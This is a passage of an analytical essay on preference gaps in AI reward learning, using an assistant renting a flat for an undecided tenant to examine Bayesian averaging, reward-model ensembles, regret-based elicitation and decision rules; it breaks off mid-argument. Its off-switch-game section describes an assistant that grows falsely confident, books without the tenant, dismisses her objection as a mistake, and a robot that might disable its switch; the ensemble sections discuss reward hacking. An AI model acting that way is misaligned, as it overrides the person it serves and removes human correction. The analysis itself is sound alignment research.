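
Any system has to act, so the assistant must either rent a flat or leave the tenant without one, and an observer could record which flats it chooses over others. On this argument, its behaviour ranks the options whatever its designers believe about gaps in preferences, so they might as well choose the ranking openly.

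The argument is right that a hidden tie-break is worse than an open one, but a series of choices need not amount to a ranking. Suppose the assistant takes the first flat on the list whenever neither is determinately better. It takes A from the list "A, B" and B from the list "B, A", which suggests a tie. But it also takes B from the list "B, A+", although it always takes A+ over A. No set of scores produces all of these choices. (Which rule such a system should follow, and whether others could exploit it, are separate questions.)

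A stronger argument builds on the exact edges that every model of a gap seems to have somewhere. *Epistemicists* about vagueness, most famously Timothy Williamson, accept exact edges. They think every borderline statement is either true or false but nobody can find out which, so a man stops being bald at an exact number of hairs. On this view, either A is better for the tenant, or B is, or they are exactly equal, and the apparent gap is ignorance that no inquiry could remove. If Broome and Chang must accept sharp edges around a gap, an epistemicist can ask why they object to a single sharp point of equality.

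Epistemicism also makes it hard to allow for real gaps in a preference ranking. Suppose A only just counts as a good home for the tenant and B only just fails to. A good home is presumably better than one that is not good, so A is better than B, even though the two still seem hard to compare. If there is a hidden line between good homes and the rest, many pairs that looked unranked are in fact ranked.

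But epistemicists must explain what determines where these lines fall. For "bald", they can point to how millions of people use the word, which may fix a boundary in a way too complicated to trace. The weight the tenant gives to location, by contrast, depends mainly on her own attitudes, and Thoma's argument gives reason to doubt that those are exact.

Even if the epistemicists are right that the tenant has an exact weight, the usual learner has a problem. Epistemicists say that nobody can discover this weight, but if her answers revealed it, somebody could discover it by asking enough questions. So the assistant should always remain uncertain within some margin, and it should not treat her answers as evidence about where in that margin her weight lies.

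### What averaging does to the gap

If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, the expected scores are the same as for a tenant with a weight of exactly 0.5: 4 each for A and B, and 4.25 for A+. The learner therefore prefers A+ to B, and the gap disappears.

A different distribution would not restore it. Because scores are linear in the weight, a learner that can ask no more questions acts as if the average weight were the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that, in general, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward can replace a distribution over reward functions with the distribution's average and behave exactly the same way. Uncertainty over sharp reward functions therefore affects behaviour only while the learner expects more evidence.

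A supporter could reply that the learner is right to prefer A+. If the tenant has an exact weight in the range, A+ beats B by up to 1.1 points and loses by at most 0.6, so it is a good bet. This is convincing if she has such a weight, but if she doesn't, nothing could make the bet turn out well or badly. The assistant may still have to pick a flat, and A+ may be a reasonable pick, but it would be wrong to conclude that she makes a mistake if she takes B.

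### Averages need a common scale

The tenant's preferences do not put the functions on a common scale, so changing the units can reverse the learner's ranking. Here are the averages for the two ends of her range.

| Functions in the average | A+ | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.6, as they stand | 4.25 | 4.0 | A+ |
| *w* = 0.4 multiplied by ten, and *w* = 0.6 | 21.35 | 23.8 | B |

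The second average ranks the flats as a single weight of about 0.42 would. Nobody would multiply by ten for no reason, but conventions that look harmless can also change the result. Suppose the assistant expresses everything in points of space. At a weight of 0.4, a point of location is worth 0.67 points of space, and at 0.6 it is worth 1.5, so the average is about 1.08. A then scores 8.5 and B scores 8.17. If the assistant instead expresses everything in points of location, which is equally consistent with the tenant's preferences, the same reasoning gives B 8.5 and A 8.17.

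One natural remedy is to rescale each function so that the worst flat on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1. With A, A+ and B on the list, A+ then averages 0.625 and B averages 0.5. If the flat with scores of 9 and 2 is added, A+ averages 0.29 and B averages 0.33, so their order reverses even though neither flat has changed.

Learners that use the Bradley-Terry model infer the scale of rewards from the noise in people's choices. But the noise reflects how reliably a person chooses, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. For example, someone might choose consistently between two shades of paint but hesitate for months over where to live.

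The problem is less serious if the tenant has an exact weight, because there may then be a fact about how much she would gain or lose at each weight she might have.

### What questions can find out

A Bayesian learner can reply that the average is only provisional, since it can always ask. Suppose the tenant has an exact weight of 0.53 and answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with the flats' scores as rewards. She picks A over B about 56% of the time. After 400 such answers, the learner's estimate is close to 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.0125, and more questions would narrow it further. (Nobody would answer 400 questions about two flats, but a learner that draws on years of her choices might have as much evidence.)

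Now suppose she has no exact weight and picks arbitrarily, so that her answers split evenly. As answers accumulate, the learner becomes just as confident, but in a weight of 0.5. This estimate depends on which questions it asked. An even split would have led it to about 0.47 if it had asked about A+ and B, and to about 0.53 if it had asked about A and the slightly larger B+. In the last case, it could not tell her from the tenant whose weight really is 0.53.

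Asking all three kinds of question would reveal a bad fit, but a learner that considers only exact weights cannot conclude that none exists. It can only move its probability towards whichever one fits least badly.

A developer could instead assume that the weight in the undecided tenant's reward function varies from day to day. Yesterday's answers are then weak evidence about today's weight, so the learner never becomes confident. It expects every new question to be useful and keeps asking as long as asking takes little time, although it never learns anything from her answers.

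### The off-switch game

False confidence matters most for a system that accepts correction only because it is uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to stop it. As in other assistance games, the robot is unsure how good the action would be for the human. If the human always stops actions that are bad for her and allows the others, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

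Suppose the tenant will stay in B unless the assistant books A+. At a weight of *w*, the booking is worth 8.5*w* − 4 to her. This runs from −0.6 to 1.1 across her range and averages 0.25, which is the expected value of booking at once. If she knows her exact weight and can cancel, she will cancel whenever the booking is bad for her, which raises the expected value to about 0.356. The assistant therefore gains about 0.106 by leaving the decision to her.

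This depends on the assumption, explicit in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), that the human knows the utility of the action and the robot does not. A tenant with a gap in her preferences does not know it either, because it has no definite value. If the assistant mistakes 400 evenly split answers about A and B for evidence of a weight near 0.5, the gain from letting her decide shrinks from 0.106 to about 0.0003, even if it expects her to choose perfectly. Almost any delay or inconvenience would then be enough reason for it to book without her.

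The problem gets worse if the assistant recognises that the tenant's choices are arbitrary. If she cancels half the time regardless of her weight, letting her decide is worth only 0.125, half as much as booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by deferring to someone whose choice is unrelated to what is good for her. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. An assistant of this kind would similarly come to book without letting the undecided tenant decide.

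Within the model, overruling someone who has no preference is harmless, but the assistant's confidence carries over to other choices and later dates. Suppose the tenant thinks it over and settles on a weight of 0.45. She now prefers B to A+, by about 4.2 to 4.0, and tries to cancel the booking. The assistant believes her weight is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0125. Since 0.45 is four standard deviations away, the assistant will probably treat her objection as a mistake.

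Making the robot more uncertain can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces that value more as the robot's options multiply. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

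A developer could sensibly add the hypothesis that the tenant has no exact weight. But the learner would then no longer be spreading probability only over sharp reward functions, and the developer would have to specify what it should do if the new hypothesis were true.

### Armstrong's openly stipulated choices

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes human preferences as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and says that no single method of combining them is the right one. He still wants to combine them into one sharp utility function, partly because he expects such a goal to stay more stable when a system modifies itself.

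His method starts from *partial preferences*, which are judgements that one thing is better than another within a small mental model of part of the world. For example, somebody might prefer going to the cinema with a friend to going alone, and most of the universe is irrelevant to that preference. By default, the method adds together preferences about the world and combines preferences about one's own identity more cautiously, to avoid losing too much on any of them. These defaults ensure that the process always reaches an answer, but people's preferences about their own preferences can override them.

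In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong distrusts elegant results and aims for an adequate one, which must not lead to disaster by the person's current values and must give any strong value a strong influence unless other values oppose it. He considers someone who has never thought about liposuction, and who will oppose it if he first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if he first hears it described as efficient. Armstrong proposes to average the weights this person would give to avoiding liposuction across possible futures in which he forms a view without undue influence. Armstrong admits that how to define those futures is vitally important and not yet settled.

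For the tenant who would reach 0.57 by walking round the neighbourhoods and 0.44 by measuring rooms, this method gives 0.505 if both futures are equally likely. A then beats B by 4.02 to 3.98, using a weight that she would not have reached in either month. Armstrong notices a version of this problem. If a value's future weight is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the system sets it to 0.5, and the person then lives in a future where she disagrees with the system. If she also wants to agree with it, the system has an incentive to manipulate her towards the weight it has chosen. His method also adds up weighted rewards, which requires a common scale, and he sets that problem aside in the essay.

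The great advantage of Armstrong's approach is that developers can inspect and change the choices. After applying it to a simple agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he thought there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. His later work on extending concepts to new situations also leaves choices open. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. The old idea of temperature, for instance, leads both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot people feel. If a value has two equally good successors, specifying a sharp target requires deciding how to combine them or which to follow.

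Once the process has produced a single function, though, a system that maximises it cannot distinguish the comparisons that came from the person from those that came from a default. Armstrong's safety test suggests a remedy. He says that small variations in the process should not lead to disastrous results, and a developer would have to run the variations to check this. She could keep all the resulting functions and count one option as determinately better than another only if every function ranked it higher. His method would then produce an admissible set, with the defaults as an explicit way of choosing when the functions disagree.

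### Eckersley's argument from impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that a powerful AI system should not have a utility function. He starts from theorems in ethics showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a small set of conditions that most people find compelling. Learning the ranking from data does not help, because a learned utility function still ranks every pair of populations and so breaks one of the conditions.

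Another of Parfit's puzzles has this form. *Small* is a small population of people with excellent lives. *Mixed* contains the same people, just as well off, plus many others whose lives are just worth living. *Level* has as many people as Mixed, all equally well off, and their lives are better than the average in Mixed but much worse than those in Small. Many people judge that Mixed is at least as good as Small, since the extra lives are worth living and harm nobody. They also judge that Level is better than Mixed and that Small is better than Level. The first two judgements imply that Level is better than Small, which contradicts the third.

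Eckersley turns such impossibility results into results about uncertainty. A system that can leave pairs unranked can avoid rejecting any of the three judgements outright, but only by leaving at least two of them undecided. If only one were undecided, the other two would imply that it was false. A system can instead spread probability over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one judgement, so the three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is a third or more. With *n* judgements in conflict, the bound is 1/*n*.

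The argument shows that no sharp target can respect all these judgements. It also applies to a Bayesian learner that maximises expected utility, even though Eckersley proposes a probability distribution over rankings as one alternative to a utility function. When the learner averages its functions in order to act, the average gives a complete ranking, so the original theorem applies to it. The learner's choices therefore follow a ranking that definitely violates at least one judgement, whereas the uncertainty was supposed to spread the violations around. Eckersley also raises the problem of setting exchange rates between objectives when a system has to trade them against each other.

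The argument does not show that the correct ranking of populations is indeterminate, because one of the three judgements may be false. Some philosophers accept that Level is better than Small. An epistemicist could accept all of Eckersley's bounds and read them as limits on how confident anyone should be about which judgement is false.

It also doesn't apply to the tenant. The theorems concern judgements that people make but that cannot all be true, whereas her preferences between flats are consistent. The only objection to giving her a weight of 0.5 is that it adds a preference for A+ over B that she doesn't have, which we can see without an impossibility theorem.

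## How could a system learn a set of reward functions?

To allow for tenants who have no exact weight, an assistant has to learn a range of weights. The simplest method treats each answer as a limit on which weights the range can include.

Before the first question, the tenant's range of weights on location, *w*, could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant shows her a flat that scores 7 for location and 3 for space, and another that scores 4 and 5. She prefers the (7, 3) flat. Their overall scores are 3 + 4*w* and 5 − *w*, so the (7, 3) flat scores higher only at weights above 0.4. She prefers a flat only if it scores higher across her whole range, so the assistant rules out every weight below 0.4. She then prefers a (3, 7) flat to a (5, 4) flat. Their scores are 7 − 4*w* and 4 + *w*, so the assistant also rules out every weight above 0.6.

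Her two answers so far don't show that she has a gap, because a tenant with an exact weight of 0.53 would have given the same ones. Saying "I cannot decide between A and B" would be evidence of a gap. A wins above 0.5 and B wins below it, so unless her weight is exactly 0.5, her range must include weights on both sides. If she also cannot decide between A+ and B, the range must reach down to 0.47 or lower. If she cannot decide between B+ (B with half a point more space) and A, it must reach up to 0.53 or higher.

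The assistant now has an outer range of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6, that her answers have not ruled out. Assuming that her range has no holes, her answers also require an inner range, from 0.47 to 0.53. Further questions can narrow the gap between the two. A (7.2, 2) flat beats B at weights above about 0.435. If she prefers it, her range starts at 0.435 or higher, and if she is undecided, it starts lower. Each such question halves the interval in which her range could start, so three questions narrow that interval to less than 0.01.

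A learner that assumes an exact weight treats the two preferences the same way but must treat the undecided answers differently.

| Tenant's answer | Undecided means a tie | Undecided means nothing | Undecided means a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers (7, 3) to (4, 5) | Weight above 0.4 | Weight above 0.4 | Whole range above 0.4 |
| Prefers (3, 7) to (5, 4) | Weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | Weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | Whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 |
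| Undecided between A and B | Weight of 0.5 | No change | Range reaches both sides of 0.5 |
| Undecided between A+ and B | No weight fits | No change | Range starts at 0.47 or lower |
| Undecided between B+ and A | No weight fits | No change | Range ends at 0.53 or higher |

The learner that discards undecided answers ends with the same numbers, 0.4 and 0.6, but it treats the interval between them as its own ignorance. Comparing A and B still looks like the best next question, because a preference either way would halve the interval, so the learner asks her again.

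This method is vulnerable to mistaken answers. If the tenant clicks on A by mistake when she compares A with B, the assistant rules out every weight below 0.5, including many that belong in her range. A developer can avoid this by having the assistant assign a probability to each possible range and lower the probability of ranges that fit an answer badly, without ruling them out. This is Bayesian learning again, but with ranges as the hypotheses. An exact weight is a range of zero width, so the learner can infer from the evidence whether the tenant has an exact weight.

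The set is harder to find when there are more considerations. With location, space and quiet, the possible weightings form a two-dimensional area, and each answer divides it along a straight line. The learner has to find the set's whole boundary, instead of just the two ends of a range as it did with two considerations.

### Planning with an imprecise reward function

Computer scientists worked with sets of reward functions long before anyone trained chatbots on comparisons. In *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) designed a system to spare people from specifying a reward for every step of a task. The system keeps all the reward functions that fit what the person has said so far. It narrows the set with bound queries, in which the person says whether a particular reward is above some number, and stops when it finds a plan that is good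 enough.

"Good enough" depends on *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for a given reward function. The system looks for the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Over weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the largest regret is 0.6 points for A+ (at a weight of 0.4) and 1.1 for B (at 0.6), so the system would pick A+. It also asks the questions that it expects to reduce regret the most, so it doesn't have to learn rewards that don't affect the plan.

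This method could use the tenant's range unchanged, but its stopping rule assumes that one function in the set is correct. If her exact weight is 0.53, more questions will bring the largest regret down to zero. If she has a gap, the largest regret in choosing between A+ and B stays at 0.6 however many questions the system asks, so a system that had to get below 0.1 before stopping would never finish. The largest regret also means little in her case, because no weight in her range is the true one and her preferences do not provide the common scale needed to measure regret.

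Long tasks also create a computational problem. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* speeds up the search by considering only plans that are best for at least one reward function in the set. Among the flats A, A+ and B, that leaves A+ and B. But they report in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that there are generally too many such plans for this to help much, so they add and remove plans during the questioning. A learner that tracks a set of reward functions for a complicated task will probably need similar approximations.

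### A model with a "cannot compare" answer

Constraints are easy to follow for two flats, but developers usually fit a statistical model to thousands of noisy answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow four answers: the person prefers the first option, prefers the second, finds them equal, or cannot compare them. The model gives each option several scores instead of one. A person tends to state a preference when one option is ahead on every score, and to answer "cannot compare" when each option is far ahead on a different score.

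With two scores, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the first option's lead on each. The model gives the four answers these strengths:

- prefer the first: (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2
- prefer the second: −(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2
- equal: *α*
- cannot compare: *γ*|*d*₁ − *d*₂|/√2 + *β*

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. *α* and *β* measure how readily the person generally gives each of the last two answers, and *γ* measures how sensitive she is to conflict.

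This model fits the tenant well, because its two scores can be the ends of her range, 0.4 and 0.6. If we multiply them by 20, so that her choices are fairly reliable, and set *α* to 1, *β* to 0 and *γ* to 0.71, the model predicts that she chooses A+ over A about 96% of the time. It also predicts that she almost always answers "cannot compare" for A and B, A+ and B, and B+ and A. The extension of Bradley-Terry that only adds ties could not produce this pattern, because it would have to place B both above and below A.

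However, the answers don't determine how wide her range is. Drago and colleagues prove that a learner can multiply the difference between the two scores by any positive number, divide *γ* by the same number, and predict the same answers. For the tenant, a range from 0.3 to 0.7 with *γ* at 0.35 fits as well as 0.4 to 0.6 with *γ* at 0.71, so a developer has to fix *γ* in advance. With two scores and *β* at 0, about 0.71 is the natural choice, because "cannot compare" then becomes likelier than a preference exactly where the two scores start to disagree. With three or more scores, there are infinitely many further solutions, so no one could identify the separate scores even from perfect data.

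Fitting is also harder, because Drago and colleagues show that a standard fitting procedure may fail to find the best solution for any model of this kind. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers. They also assume that the developer knows how many scores there are. Their paper is mostly theory, illustrated on a small simulated grid, so it does not show how well the model fits real annotators' answers.

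### Several reward models that must agree

Wang suggests using an *ensemble*, a group of models whose outputs a system combines, usually by a vote or an average. This design needs no new statistical model. Wang's ensemble contains several reward models that give slightly different weights to the same objectives, and it requires unanimity. If every model ranks the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If the models conflict, it treats the choice as hard.

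For example, three models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all rank A+ above A, but their rankings of A and B differ, and still differ when A+ replaces A, as the small-improvement test requires. This is close to Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury of permissible rankings, from which Wang takes the idea.

Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and says he does not aim to test whether it is feasible. He expects it to be slower and use more resources than a single model. The ensemble's output also depends heavily on where the weights come from. Models with weights of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 would all rank A+ above B, so the system would report a preference that the tenant does not have. The constraint method could supply better weights, since models at the two ends of the tenant's range are enough to reproduce every comparison.

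He distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up across a range of possible weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one weighting is correct but unknown, while his ensemble assumes that none is correct. The calculations for the flats could be identical under both assumptions, but a system that assumed a correct weighting existed would then have reason to search for it.

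### Existing ensembles measure something else

Developers already use ensembles of reward models, mainly to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score from the learned reward without doing what people wanted. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) places work by Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) in a pessimistic tradition, in which the system assumes a lower reward where the reward models disagree. It proposes replacing the single reward for each answer with a probability distribution over rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty.

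Pessimism makes less sense when disagreement between the reward functions reflects a gap in the tenant's preferences than when it is a sign of error. A flat that scores 4 for both location and space has the same overall score at every weight, so a pessimistic assistant would rank it above A and B, even though the tenant cannot rank it against either.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) adds a second signal, the variability of annotators' answers, and reduces the reward based on both kinds of uncertainty. In Singha's tests with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations, the system kept safety violations near zero, while violations by the comparison systems rose almost in proportion to the noise. This is useful protection against bad data, but the system would also treat a person's undecided answers as noise and learn to avoid the options she finds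 hard to compare.

Another group of methods, which *RewardUQ* traces partly to work on distributional preference learning by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a mean and a variance for each option's reward. These cannot represent the tenant's preferences. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, A and B both have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.23, while A+ has a mean of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If the model treats the rewards as independent and normally distributed, it gives A+ a 76% chance of beating A and the same chance of beating B. But she definitely prefers A+ to A and has no preference between A+ and B. An ensemble preserves this difference because each member uses a single weight to score all the flats.

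There is some evidence that keeping more than one reward function changes how a system behaves. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated assistance games in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the human's utility function never handed the decision back to the human, but robots that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes did. The simulated human had one utility function, though, so the distribution represented the robots' uncertainty about that function rather than indeterminacy in the human's preferences.

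### What the 2026 experiments measured

The closest experiments also assume exact weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm whose teacher overlooks part of the task. Someone showing the arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. A method from the same group's earlier work detects which features the teacher neglected. The robot then keeps what it learned about the other features and relearns the neglected ones from scratch by asking the teacher to compare pairs of movements that differ in them.

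In simulations across 20 combinations of neglected features, this beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, for one combination after four questions. Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people in which some questions came with an explanation of which feature to watch. The new starting point and the explanations each made the robot's estimate more accurate (p < 0.001 for both).

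These results show that a robot can reduce its ignorance faster by asking about what it doesn't know. They provide little evidence about preference gaps, because the experimenters chose the reward weights themselves, told the participants what the robot should aim for, and measured how well it recovered those weights. The explanations could even hide a gap. If the assistant tells the tenant to look only at location when she compares A with B, she will pick A, and her answer won't show how she trades location against space. Merker and colleagues found a related problem in simulation. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, questions with explanations helped at first, but accuracy later fell because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which may have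 been due to a small preference gap or just an unclear instruction.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn a set of weightings for values such as safety and comfort, but each weighting belongs to a different group of people. Their algorithm sorts people into these groups and also learns how well each course of action serves each value. They tested it on simulated agents in two environments, with ten runs in each.

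| | Firefighters | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Achievement, safety, comfort |
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| True weightings | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparisons predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Best earlier algorithm tested | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The algorithm would suit the two flatmates with weights of 0.42 and 0.58, since it could put them in separate groups. It would not suit the undecided tenant, because it assigns every agent exactly one weighting and its data include no "cannot compare" answer, only preference for one option or indifference. For the car, the algorithm compressed 14 weightings into about five and still predicted most comparisons. However, merging neighbouring weightings can remove the extreme ones, which determine where a gap begins, so the results suggest caution about using such groups as an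 admissible set.

### Too little data or a real gap?

Two reward models can disagree about A and B because the tenant has no exact weight, or because she has one and the developer has too few answers to locate it. To test which, the developer can collect more answers, retrain the models and see whether the disagreement shrinks. If the tenant has an exact weight, it will, since four times as many choices between A and B halve the standard deviation of the estimated weight. If she has a gap and can say so, the outer range will shrink towards the inner one, but the inner range will remain, because her later answers will keep confirming it.

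The test fails if she has to choose. If her choices between A and B are arbitrary and split evenly, they pull every model in the ensemble towards a weight of 0.5. Every model then ranks A+ above B, so under Wang's unanimity rule she counts as preferring A+, even though her gap is as wide as before. Ordinary training on forced choices will therefore remove a gap that the ensemble could have represented.

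*AERO* (2026), which is about choosing the comparisons on which a developer should collect human feedback, splits the uncertainty of a prediction into the part that would remain if one model were correct and the part that comes from disagreement between plausible models. The uncertainty is all disagreement if half the models are certain that the tenant will pick A and half are certain that she will pick B, but none of it is disagreement if every model predicts an even split. A developer looking for gaps should therefore also examine pairs on which the models have come to agree on an even split. Such a split is only a reason to ask further questions, since an indifferent tenant would produce it too, and the small-improvement test can distinguish indifference from a gap.

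Reward models can also agree because they were built from the same underlying model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving requested more data wherever an ensemble of reward models was uncertain. It reports that this worked no better than requesting data at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving partly blamed the use of a single underlying language model for the whole ensemble. Agreement within such an ensemble doesn't show that the data are sufficient or that the person has a preference.

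Disagreement can also persist without a gap. The assistant would not learn how much location matters from a thousand more comparisons between flats in the same street, so the new data have to vary the trade-off on which the models disagree. If the tenant cares about noise and the models have no way to represent it, her answers may look inconsistent however many she gives. Pooling answers from people with different exact weights has the same effect. Even the model with four answers can mislead. If the developer lets *γ* vary, copies of the model can fit the data equally well but never converge on the same width for the range.

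So a developer should not infer a gap from persistent disagreement alone. The evidence is stronger if the new questions target the disputed trade-off, the answers come from one person who knows the relevant facts, and she says she is still undecided when the assistant slightly improves either option. A tenant with an exact weight that nobody can discover might still pass all these checks.

Questions can also close a gap while the assistant is measuring it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) treats people's preferences as fuzzy and presents a chat system that helps people clarify them. The system guesses why a user approved or disapproved of an agent's behaviour, suggests other features to consider, and lets the user revise the assessment. In two studies with 30 participants in total, it captured their personal definitions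 of good behaviour more accurately than simpler systems did. But if the tenant began with a gap and settled on 0.45 during such a conversation, the models' disagreement would shrink as it would if she had held that weight all along. The assistant should keep her earlier answers, including the undecided ones, so that a developer can at least see that her range narrowed while she was answering.

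## What should a system do when its target does not rank the options?

Even if an assistant learned the tenant's range of weights as accurately as possible, it would still have to rent her a flat today. Suppose the assistant's list now includes a compromise, flat C, which scores 3.9 for both location and space, so its overall score is 3.9 at every weight. C beats A at weights below 0.475 and beats B at weights above 0.525. The tenant therefore has a preference gap between every pair of flats on the list.

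| Flat | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

(Regret, as before, is the shortfall from the best flat on the list at the same weight.)

### Four rules for an unranked list

*Maximality* rejects a flat only if a single other flat beats it at every admissible weight. None of the three flats beats another at every admissible weight, so the assistant may rent any of them. *E-admissibility*, a rule that goes back to Isaac Levi, allows a flat only if it is best at some admissible weight. A is best at weights of 0.5 and above, and B at weights of 0.5 and below. A or B always scores at least 4.0, so C is never best and the assistant may not rent it.

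*Maximin* picks the flat whose worst score is highest, which is C (3.9, against 3.6 for the others). *Minimax regret*, the rule behind Regan and Boutilier's planning system, picks the flat whose largest regret is smallest, which is also C (0.5, against 0.8).

Maximality assumes the least. It compares flats at one weight at a time, so it needs no common scale for the different utility functions, but it can leave the assistant with a long list of permitted flats. E-admissibility needs no common scale either, but it assumes that the assistant should act as somebody with an exact weight would, and such a person would never choose C. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds it implausible that the assistant may rent C when the only alternative is A, or when the only alternative is B, but not when all three are available.

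Maximin needs a common scale because it compares A's score at one weight with B's score at another. If the assistant expresses every score in points of space, the worst scores are 6.0 for A, 7.3 for B and 6.5 for C, so maximin picks B. If it uses points of location instead, maximin picks A. Maximin is also pessimistic, like existing reward-model ensembles, and pessimism is more appropriate when the system doesn't know a preference than when there is no preference to know.

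Minimax regret also has the scale problem, and its choice can depend on flats it does not select. Suppose we add a well-located but tiny flat that scores 8.2 for location and 0.2 for space. With a weight of 0.6 on location, it scores 5.0 overall, which raises C's largest regret to 1.1, while A's stays at 0.8. The assistant would now rent A, although neither A nor C has changed.

A developer can also combine rules. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, says Levi preferred to find the E-admissible options first and then take the one with the best worst case. For the tenant, that order eliminates C before its safe score can count, and leaves A and B tied.

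### Two boxes and a bonus

So far the assistant has known which flat each choice would bring. Caspar Hare's puzzle of *opaque sweetening* adds risk. A coin toss decided which of two boxes holds the keys to flat A and which holds the keys to flat B, and the assistant has not seen the result. Someone then adds a small bonus to the right-hand box, so it holds A+ or B+.

| Coin | Left-hand box | Right-hand box |
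|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B+ |
| Tails | B | A+ |

Hare argues that the assistant must take the box with the bonus. In one of his arguments, as Lederman presents it, we imagine a third box that holds A+ on heads and B+ on tails. That box is better than the left-hand one however the coin fell. It also offers the same chances of the same flats as the right-hand box, so anyone who cares only about the flats should find these two boxes equally good. The right-hand box must then be better than the left-hand one.

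The opposing argument is based on the tenant's preferences under each result of the toss. If the coin fell heads, the choice is between A and B+, and if it fell tails, the choice is between B and A+. She has no preference in either case. The assistant can work this out before it opens either box, and on Hare's principle of *recognition*, that is enough to permit taking either one. Miriam Schoenfield objects that people who insist on the bonus are demanding choices that are certain to bring no improvement in value.

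Unanimity over expected utilities favours the bonus. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the left-hand box has an expected score of 4.0 and the right-hand box has 4.25. Ralf Bader has shown that a weaker principle gives the same result. The right-hand box *stochastically dominates* the left-hand box. For any flat we pick, it gives the tenant at least as good a chance of getting something she likes at least as much as that flat, and for some flats it gives her a better chance of getting something she prefers.

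Lederman adds a new argument against recognition. In his example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. Yet she has no preference about some swaps, such as two of her marbles for four matchsticks. In one coin-toss game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, which is worth nothing to her on average. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, which is worth one free marble. She should surely prefer the second game. But on heads she would be comparing a loss of two marbles with a loss of four matchsticks, and on tails a gain of four marbles with a gain of four matchsticks. Plausibly she has no preference in either comparison, so recognition permits her to choose the first game and pass up the free marble.

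That seems a good reason to give up recognition and have the assistant take the bonus.

### A coin toss that is better than either result

Accepting the bonus doesn't settle the harder question of whether Mira should prefer to play what Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She does not prefer either prize to what she already has, but on average she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept.

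The principle Lederman calls *Negative Dominance* implies that Mira should not prefer the gamble to staying put. Under this principle, anyone who prefers one gamble to another only because of the prizes must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Hare's argument for the bonus does not help here, because swapping heads and tails still leaves two prizes that Mira does not prefer to staying put.

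But a short chain of reasoning leads to the opposite answer.

1. Winning or losing four matchsticks on a coin toss is worth nothing to Mira, and so is winning or losing four marbles. A four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance should also be worth nothing.
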